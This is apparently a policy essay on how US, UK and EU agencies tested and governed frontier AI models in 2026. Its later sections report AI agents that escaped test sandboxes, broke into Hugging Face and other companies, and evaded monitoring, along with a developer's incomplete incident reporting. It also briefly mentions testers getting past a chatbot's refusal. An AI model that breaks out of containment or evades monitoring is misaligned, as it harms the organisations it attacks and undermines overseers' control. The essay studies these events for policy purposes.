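Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington on Sunday 14 June, and Fall held technical meetings with them and administration officials the next day. The talks stalled on Tuesday. According to press reports, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider currently impossible.

Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with breaking the deadlock by pressing Commerce to work with the company. Bessent, who had passed on the complaint that led to the controls, thus also helped to end them. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were also discussing a shared method for judging when a jailbreak is serious.

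On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter granting this permission refers to "appropriate safeguards", according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The passages Reddie quotes contain no reference to a test and no explanation of what had changed since 12 June. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls completely, according to Cyber Security News's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

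In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce how it evaluated models and distinguished between them (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler did not give developers a clear standard when he testified in July, but he warned that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme in Trump's order of 2 June. That order did not authorise compulsory licensing, but Commerce had found another law that could have much the same effect.

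The threat gives developers a reason to cooperate with testers. But they also have reason to be careful about what they volunteer, because Anthropic had told the government who was using Mythos, and that information strengthened the case for controls.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI was again only peripheral to the decisions.

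The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that the government's hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the June takedown. OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June while the Anthropic controls were in force. Hostility may still explain why Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline. But Fable was already in public use when officials became worried, which made any action more urgent and more disruptive than holding back a model before its release.

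By October the government had a more regular procedure. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce was managing voluntary reviews and had already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The June order gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models the order covered, but Commerce had kept much of the work.

### Personal access and agency structure

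Bessent and Cairncross both wanted Fable taken down on 12 June, but the episode deepened their quarrel over whether the Treasury was too involved and Cairncross too slow. The accounts of the quarrel come from unnamed people, and a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told Axios that both men were part of a team "working closely together". The reported dispute was over who should lead rather than what to do about the model, which makes it closer to a turf fight than to a conflict of missions.

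Lutnick also gained from the affair. He had reportedly been out of favour, partly because he did not seem to know his department's jurisdiction well. After the letter, a senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem".

One could conclude that personal relations and speed mattered far more than how the government divides its work. Transformer attributes the takedown to a fight for influence among people the president listened to. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blames a clash of personalities and quotes a source who thought Anthropic and the administration "speak in different languages". Jassy's conversation with Bessent led to action in about a day, while CAISI's tests seem to have changed nothing. On this view, moving CAISI to another department would not have changed the outcome.

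This explains the timing well, but not why a worry about hackers led to a ban on foreigners. Bessent could take Jassy's call but had no obvious power over an AI model, whereas Lutnick could restrict exports without another department's consent. The government's response therefore depended on which department held which legal power. The government also had no office responsible for receiving reports of jailbreaks and no settled procedure for checking them and deciding how serious they were, which made personal access to officials more important. The June order had given agencies 60 days to design a testing framework, and only ten days had passed.

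Personalities explain the NSA's position less well, because the agency wanted export controls before Jassy called anyone. It may simply have judged the danger correctly. But controls would also have kept a powerful hacking tool away from foreign states while American agencies went on using it. The public evidence does not show whether the agency was motivated by the danger, this advantage, or both.

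### The clearing house for software flaws

The June order also provided for Gold Eagle, the clearing house for software flaws that the White House launched in July. A clearing house can collect reports and remove duplicates, and it might reduce the number of agencies that a company has to warn.

Public evidence of Gold Eagle's results is scarce. In October AI found serious flaws, some decades old, in PHP, software that runs millions of websites. Governments and companies took sites offline while they installed patches. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, described the episode in a letter of 17 November that did not mention Gold Eagle (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They wrote that American defences were "not keeping pace" and asked for a national plan to find and repair flaws.

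That omission does not prove that the clearing house failed, because a clearing house cannot test and install patches for other organisations. As the senators note, this work can take organisations weeks or months after a patch becomes available, because a change to one system may break another.

### AI agents that broke into real companies

In the second half of 2026, officials had to deal with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, breaking into the systems of real companies and other organisations with no criminal involved. The models belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). In the best-known case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software.

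Several of these agents had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. Critics, including the non-profit testing organisation METR, said that developers had contributed to the break-ins by deliberately lowering safeguards during tests. Testers need to lower safeguards to see a model's full abilities, so any company or government office that runs such tests needs a secure sandbox.

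Hundreds of incidents, and possibly tens of thousands, may have gone on for months before OpenAI's staff detected them, according to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The larger figure includes not only break-ins but also cases where agents evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Companies increasingly use other AI systems to watch their agents, because there are too many agents for people to supervise.

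METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that METR could publish some findings, including those about potentially catastrophic risks, but that nondisclosure agreements covered other parts of its work. By contrast, after Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its own office to study reports from working reactors.

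The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without permission. Prosecutors would struggle to show intent in many of these cases because no person had asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wanted agencies to use existing laws first. He argued that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue deceptive practices, and that courts could ask whether the people who designed the sandboxes, handed out the passwords and started the tests had taken reasonable care.

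CAISI, by then called CAISSI, could test models but could not compel a company to hand over its records. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in early August the White House was working with developers on safety measures that it kept secret, and that lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc".

As at Fukushima, several bodies had some connection to the problem, but none was clearly required to act. However, there is little sign that agencies fought over these incidents or hid information from each other. Gaps in the law are a simpler explanation for the weak response. In December, witnesses and lawmakers were still asking for a requirement to report serious incidents.

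### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump met the heads of AI companies, who had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Five days later he created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate the government's work on AI. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and Wiles.

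Reports differ on who leads the task force with Clayton. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names Ferguson as joint head, while Curi calls Kupor a co-chair. Curi also describes an administration divided between Bessent and Wiles, who had encouraged some oversight, and Sacks and Michael, who feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Clayton was supposed to bring the factions together, much as he coordinates the intelligence agencies. Kupor said AI regulation might end up divided among several agencies, though he thought it was too early to tell.

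The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, adopted a charter and began a 120-day term that runs until mid-February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological dangers, and control of the models themselves. The council includes Sacks, one of the best-known opponents of stricter rules, who joined earlier in the year.

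CISA, which defends civilian networks, was missing from the public plans, although the June order had made it one of three bodies designing the testing framework. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA, the Force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators. CISA may have contributed in private, or the administration may have overlooked it because it was weak. About 1,000 of its workers had left, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026), and it still had no permanent director in November. Both explanations are better supported than a deliberate attempt by the intelligence agencies to take its work.

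The absence mattered because CISA would be a natural recipient for reports of attacks that used AI. By mid-November the Force was discussing how to get critical industries to submit such reports (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Companies might be less willing to send them, because the law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December.

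Cantwell and Rounds tried to give the civilian agencies a larger role. Their first letter, on 13 October, asked Clayton and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISSI lead the writing of safety standards and to give it more money and experts. They wanted CAISSI and the Energy Department's laboratories to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for attempts to escape a sandbox. Universities and qualified private testers would do further tests, which would add testers with different skills and reduce the developers' control over who examines their models. The NSA would have a supporting role in developing defensive tools.

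Their November letter was more specific about the division of labour. NIST would write standards for AI agents and measure how well defensive tools worked, and CISA would help hospitals, banks and utilities adopt them. The senators also asked the Force to assign responsibilities to each agency and set measurable goals. They apparently thought nobody had done this, after a year in which Treasury, Commerce, the NSA and several White House offices had all been involved.

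Congress may not wait for the Force's answer. The Democrats won both houses in November, and at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December they promised investigations and new rules for AI companies. A bipartisan group of three representatives had already published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers publish and follow safety plans, with civil penalties for violations. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, objected that Congress might take two or three years to develop a rule, by which time the technology would have changed. The new Congress meets in January, about six weeks before the Force's term ends.

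## The United Kingdom: a testing institute in the science ministry with ties to the security services

The United Kingdom has one main government tester, UK AISI, and the country's security services have, at least in public, helped it rather than competed with it. The institute was part of the science ministry until July 2026, when it moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. UK AISI has more money than CAISI and can publish its findings, but it cannot force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. In September 2026, it lost early access to new American models for 17 days because the White House had asked developers to withhold them.

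### From taskforce to institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to Sunak, and its advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence service. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Sunak had created DSIT that year to help make the country a science and technology "superpower", as Dunlop recounts in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*.

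The institute's concerns were broad at first. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed the dangers of AI as including loss of trust in society, concentration of power in a few hands, and threats to public safety and international security. By spring 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. It had also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes have since adopted Inspect, and that the UK institute attracted leading specialists although it paid less than private companies.

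### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025 DSIT renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave bias and freedom of speech alone. The change also brought closer work with three parts of the government:

- The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, joined the institute in a new team on criminal misuse of AI, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament.
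- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, helped assess scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks, contributed its knowledge of cyberattacks.

In the DSIT letter describing the last two, the minister also warned that some future risks might not come from people misusing AI. The institute therefore kept its work on models that might escape human control.

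The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models, which have security weaknesses of their own. The Ministry of Defence has a reason to want capable models, as the NSA does in the United States. But DSIT described the work as joint assessments, and a partnership is weak evidence that the ministry has influenced any result.

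Narrowing the remit had a clearer drawback. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinated their work. Harms such as discrimination and invasions of privacy could go without a remedy. The institute's mission became clearer partly because it left such problems to other bodies.

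### Staff who connect the institute to the rest of government

Several senior staff have had close ties to other parts of the government. Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, became interim director. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has, citing these connections and the institute's work with the NCSC.

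An official who knows both organisations can find the right expert and explain what the testers need. Such links may work better than a written agreement, but they depend on individuals. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, but the government had not yet chosen her replacement as the prime minister's AI adviser. The announcement came a day before the press reported that the White House wanted developers to withhold models from the institute.

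The institute could still get a warning to the prime minister quickly. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Though "highly uncertain", the directors believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

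In Japan in 2011, by contrast, officials close to the prime minister had radiation forecasts but did not tell him about them. But the British letter was not about one company's product, so it did not test whether the institute would publicly oppose a release.

### How the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The institute ran two kinds of cyber test. In "capture the flag" exercises, which ranged from basic to expert level, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The other kind simulated network attacks that required a long series of steps. The institute had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

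The model finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, if the attempts were independent. Even if the true rate were 7%, an attacker who made 30 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.93³⁰), assuming no defender noticed the failures.

The institute also tracks how quickly models improve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The first rate means growth of about 2.8 times over a year, and the second about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a lasting change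 or a single jump. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's attack simulations, so the institute will need harder ones to measure further progress.

The AI Security Institute published its main results and the limits of its simulations, but did not attribute any change in Anthropic's model or release plans to its tests. Anthropic had already announced the model, with restrictions in place, before the institute published. Private results could have influenced the company earlier, but the public evidence shows only that the institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had said.

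Tests of safeguards are easier to connect to repairs, because they show a developer which requests get through. In May 2026 four of the institute's experts tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to look for a way around the refusal. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* states that developers use such findings to strengthen their safeguards. The government has an interest in making its institute look useful, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents also list vulnerabilities that the institute found.

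### Money, political backing or organisation

Press estimates of the institute's budget range from six to more than eight times CAISI's, depending on whether they count CAISI's loan. Even by the lower estimate, from Transformer, the institute has up to about twice as much money per employee as CAISI, and it can spend that money on computing power as well as salaries.

More money and staff are therefore the simplest explanation for why the institute appears to find more flaws than CAISI. Political backing helps explain its larger budget. A president ordered the creation of the American institute, but Congress decided how much it could spend. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually fund what the prime minister wants. The British institute has also lasted through three prime ministers from two parties, and Burnham, who leads Labour, publicly credited his Conservative predecessor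 Sunak with founding it.

Stable leadership is a weaker explanation, because the British institute kept testing through several changes of director. Oliver Ilott was director during its first year, Beaumont later became interim director, and de Zoete and Burnikell held the post by November 2026. CAISI's changes of director were, however, faster and more political.

How the government divides the work probably matters too. Busuioc found that agencies cooperate when a partner strengthens their reputation without threatening their special role. The NCSC can use the institute's results to warn organisations about new attacks, and the institute does not defend networks or spy. It isn't a regulator either, so regulators have little to fear from it. However, most public descriptions of this cooperation come from the government, and a security service would be unlikely to disclose that it had withheld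 information.

British agencies may also have had less to fight over, because the institute could only test and advise. In Washington, control of testing could bring influence over whether an American company was allowed to release its most valuable product.

### Growth and safety in the same department

Like the Commerce Department in the United States, DSIT was responsible for both testing AI and helping the AI industry grow. Leung's two jobs also combined these responsibilities. When she stepped back, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised her both for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres.

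The Atomic Energy Commission similarly combined promoting nuclear power with overseeing its safety, and it withheld an alarming accident study. There is no comparable evidence against the institute, which published alarming results about a leading company's model while its department was trying to attract AI investment. But the institute's tests did not stop anyone from building or selling a model, so they conflicted with the department's promotion of AI much less than reactor licensing conflicted with the commission's promotion of nuclear power.

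In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not test models, so the letter raises no direct doubt about the institute's results. But Clifford's case shows how easily people move between the government and the companies whose cooperation the institute needs.

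In July 2026 Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT, the science ministry. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI Taskforce would develop the overall strategy and pursue growth. As under DSIT, the institute is part of the department in charge of promoting AI in government.

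Responsibility for other AI policy became more scattered. The renamed business department received frontier and emerging technologies, and the culture department received the government's AI incubator (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Ball doubted that the AI minister would oversee much of this day to day. A consultant who works with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

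The move may have begun as a fight between departments over control. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that the plan started inside the Cabinet Office, which gained the institute. But the Cabinet Office also gave up several units in the same reorganisation, including the one that checks foreign investments for security risks. The official reason was to spread technology policy across government. The institute may have benefited from moving closer to the prime minister, even if officials elsewhere lost time.

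### Seventeen days without early access

The institute's greatest difficulty in 2026 came from the American government. In late September the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It said this was "because they’re American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, cites a Politico report that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

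The White House may not have been the only cause. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A company can have other reasons to refuse, such as a tight release schedule. The institute had no legal power to require the model.

The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is more than half of the 30 days of early access that the June executive order allows American agencies, so a similar delay could leave British testers with little time before a release. On 12 October the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models after talks with developers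 and the US government.

Putting American testers first also had a drawback for Americans. The two countries' institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, so delaying the British one held up a second tester with more money and different staff. Both institutes could have tested the models at the same time, though the White House could reasonably want its own agencies to see the most dangerous abilities first.

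The institute does not need early access or anyone's permission to test open-weight models, because it can download them after release. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Network defenders who are warned about a closed model therefore have less time to prepare before similar abilities become available to everyone.

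Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could also help private British testing firms grow and set requirements for firms that examine critical systems. The government has estimated that the British industry for checking AI could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The proposal would make the institute less dependent on American developers, but its role in helping the industry grow would conflict with its role in setting the industry's standards.

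### The argument over compulsory testing

Keir Starmer's government, which preceded Burnham's, was drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Britain still had no such law in late 2026. After AI agents broke into the website Hugging Face that July, members of Parliament pressed the government on whether voluntary commitments were enough. Narayan (2026) replied to one committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

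The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in October, then representatives of four developers, and finally the institute and senior officials. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised the institute but identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, compel companies to report incidents and stop a release. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a developer disagree about a model's safety.

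Ministers emphasised different dangers. On 30 November Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) had already described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

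These positions fit the ministers' jobs, since a business secretary has to worry about what companies can buy and sell. They are also compatible, because Burnham wanted an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and Reynolds objected to Britain legislating alone. Still, the government has so far left testing voluntary, as Scharpf's account of negative coordination would predict. Testing stays voluntary by default if ministers do not agree on a law.

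Both supporters and opponents of a law can cite the 17-day interruption. Supporters can point out that voluntary cooperation stopped as soon as the White House asked for it to stop. Opponents can answer that a British law would not have changed what the White House wanted, and that a developer facing conflicting demands from two governments might delay its British release. A duty to submit models before selling them in Britain would work only if developers valued the British market enough to comply.

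Meanwhile, the government has looked for powers in a bill it was already taking through Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed examining whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI. Officials would also consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. The institute and the NCSC would work out how to respond when AI agents cause an incident. In two pilots, the government had used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its own systems.

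The need for such defences was growing. Burnham told the committee that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The government can repair public systems without a developer's consent, so it can act on some of what the institute learns even without the power to stop a release, but it cannot protect every private company in the same way.

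## The European Union and France: testing powers in Brussels, security knowledge in national governments

The European Union already had a law allowing compulsory testing while British ministers were still debating whether to introduce it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and ask developers to withdraw them from sale. But the security services of the 27 member states hold most of the knowledge about real threats, because the EU treaties leave national security to each state.

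### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the AI Office the job of enforcing the act's rules on general-purpose models. The office is not a separate agency but part of the Commission, which also promotes AI. The act's first article likewise aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

The strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk". The act presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations posed this risk. The table shows how the act divides the work and, except for Article 55, follows the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

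| Article | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Member states keep their powers over national security | The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities | They must report "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days |
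| 75 | The AI Office supervises many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model | National authorities supervise most others |
| 78 | Officials must protect trade secrets and security interests, and delete data they no longer need | They may still exchange information and warnings |
| 90 | A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model | The Commission decides whether to act |
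| 91 | The Commission can request documents and other information from a developer | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model | It must first consult the AI Board, where each member state has one representative |

The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the developer is following the rules when its documents do not show this. The Commission can ask for access to the model through its API or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. This is much more than the black-box access that many outside testers get. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

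The AI Board has no veto over an evaluation, which makes deadlock less likely than under Scharpf's negative coordination. Its members must have the authority to coordinate the national bodies that apply the act, but they need not come from a security service. An evaluation of a model's hacking ability could therefore go through the required consultation without involving anyone who knows how hostile states attack networks.

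Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but the article does not attach this condition to withdrawal. CAISI and the British institute have no comparable power.

### What changed in July 2026

The Commission proposed changes to the act in 2025, and they became law as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law's publication to 24 July, three days before it came into force. The amendments did not change the rules on information requests, evaluations, scientific alerts, confidentiality or national security. The important change for the division of labour was to Article 75.

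An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot, that uses an AI model. The Commission already had exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The amended Article 75 also gives the AI Office exclusive authority over many systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI in products with their own safety laws and AI used by police, border guards, courts and some financial institutions. National authorities supervise these, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

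The AI Office's powers over systems are in some ways stronger than its powers over models. For systems, it can inspect a company's premises, order the company to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The articles on models mention requests for information and access but not inspections. A company such as OpenAI, which sells a chatbot built on its own model, falls under both sets of powers, though inspecting an office in California would be difficult.

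Lawmakers wanted to prevent "overlaps, inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They treated overlap as a problem, whereas Landau argued that it can catch mistakes. They probably gave up little, because countries had been late in setting up their own arrangements for the act, according to the same preamble, and a national authority with hardly any staff would have added little as a second tester.

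### One incident and its handovers

If criminals got around the safeguards of an American model sold in Europe and used it to shut down a Lyon hospital's computers, notice of the attack and authority to act on it would pass between several bodies.

**The hospital warns France.** NIS2, a separate EU directive from 2022, requires essential organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant cyberattack. In France, the warning would naturally go to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. ANSSI can examine the damaged computers but may not be able to tell that the attackers used AI.

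**The developer warns Brussels.** The company finds the attack in its records and must decide whether it was a "serious incident". The act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hospital restores its computers in three days and no patient suffers, the company could argue that it has nothing to report. A voluntary 2025 code of practice sets firmer deadlines for the companies that signed it, including two days to report disruptions of critical infrastructure.

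By this point France knows how the attack worked and the AI Office knows which model was involved. Article 64 requires member states to help the AI Office with its tasks. But if French intelligence has linked the criminals to a foreign government, France can withhold that information, because the treaties do not oblige a state to disclose what it considers essential to its security.

When the AI Office investigates, it can ask the developer for records, and it may talk to the company informally first. If the scientific panel suspects a wider danger, it can send an alert, and the Commission must inform the AI Board before using its powers in response. The panel has no access of its own to the model but can ask the Commission to request information for it, so its role is more to give a second assessment of the evidence than to run its own tests.

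**The AI Office needs national help to understand the result.** ANSSI could tell the AI Office whether most European hospitals would withstand the attack, or lend it an expert, but the AI Office cannot order ANSSI to reveal national security secrets.

The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict the model, but the hospitals' own technicians have to repair their networks, with advice from national agencies. The European process gives the developer more chance to respond and the public clearer rules than the US Commerce Department's sudden restrictions on Anthropic did, but it would probably take longer.

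If the fault lay instead in medical software that another company had built on the model, a national authority would investigate. If that authority could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have up to 30 days to supply what it considered relevant. The act would not apply at all to a system built exclusively for defence and used by an army.

### The first requests to developers

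The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the new enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in Europe, had found the office very cooperative until then.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Checking for a missing form is much easier than checking a company's security, so the larger number does not show that copyright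 took more of the office's time.

Developers have a legal duty to answer the Commission's requests. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. As a last resort, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. These powers make the AI Office less dependent on developers' goodwill than the British institute is.

The office's technical capacity is harder to judge than its legal powers. The Commission set up the office in 2024 with a planned staff of about 140, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so only some of them would be able to test a model. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The AI Act also requires the Commission to designate outside testing centres that can advise it and the national authorities.

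In October the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which AI agents had broken into real companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's summary of that report, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), says that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but that the office found them insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies. A request for information is an earlier stage than an evaluation, in which the office would test the model itself.

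### Whether the law covers tests and near misses

Lawyers objected that the AI Act might not apply to the escaped agents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents had escaped during tests. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's network is in the real world. But the act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a product outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not obviously fit that description. The exclusion would also be a weaker defence if the model was already on sale.

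The exclusion is strongest for pre-deployment evaluations, so a developer might be able to refuse the AI Office access to an unreleased model, even though the office could demand access to the same model once it was on sale in Europe. If so, the Commission has a strong power to respond to a dangerous model but depends partly on developers' voluntary cooperation to find the danger in time.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report about agents that had targeted RubyGems, an online repository of software components, in May. Independent researchers revealed that episode in September. OpenAI said its agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried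 to exploit security flaws. It also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

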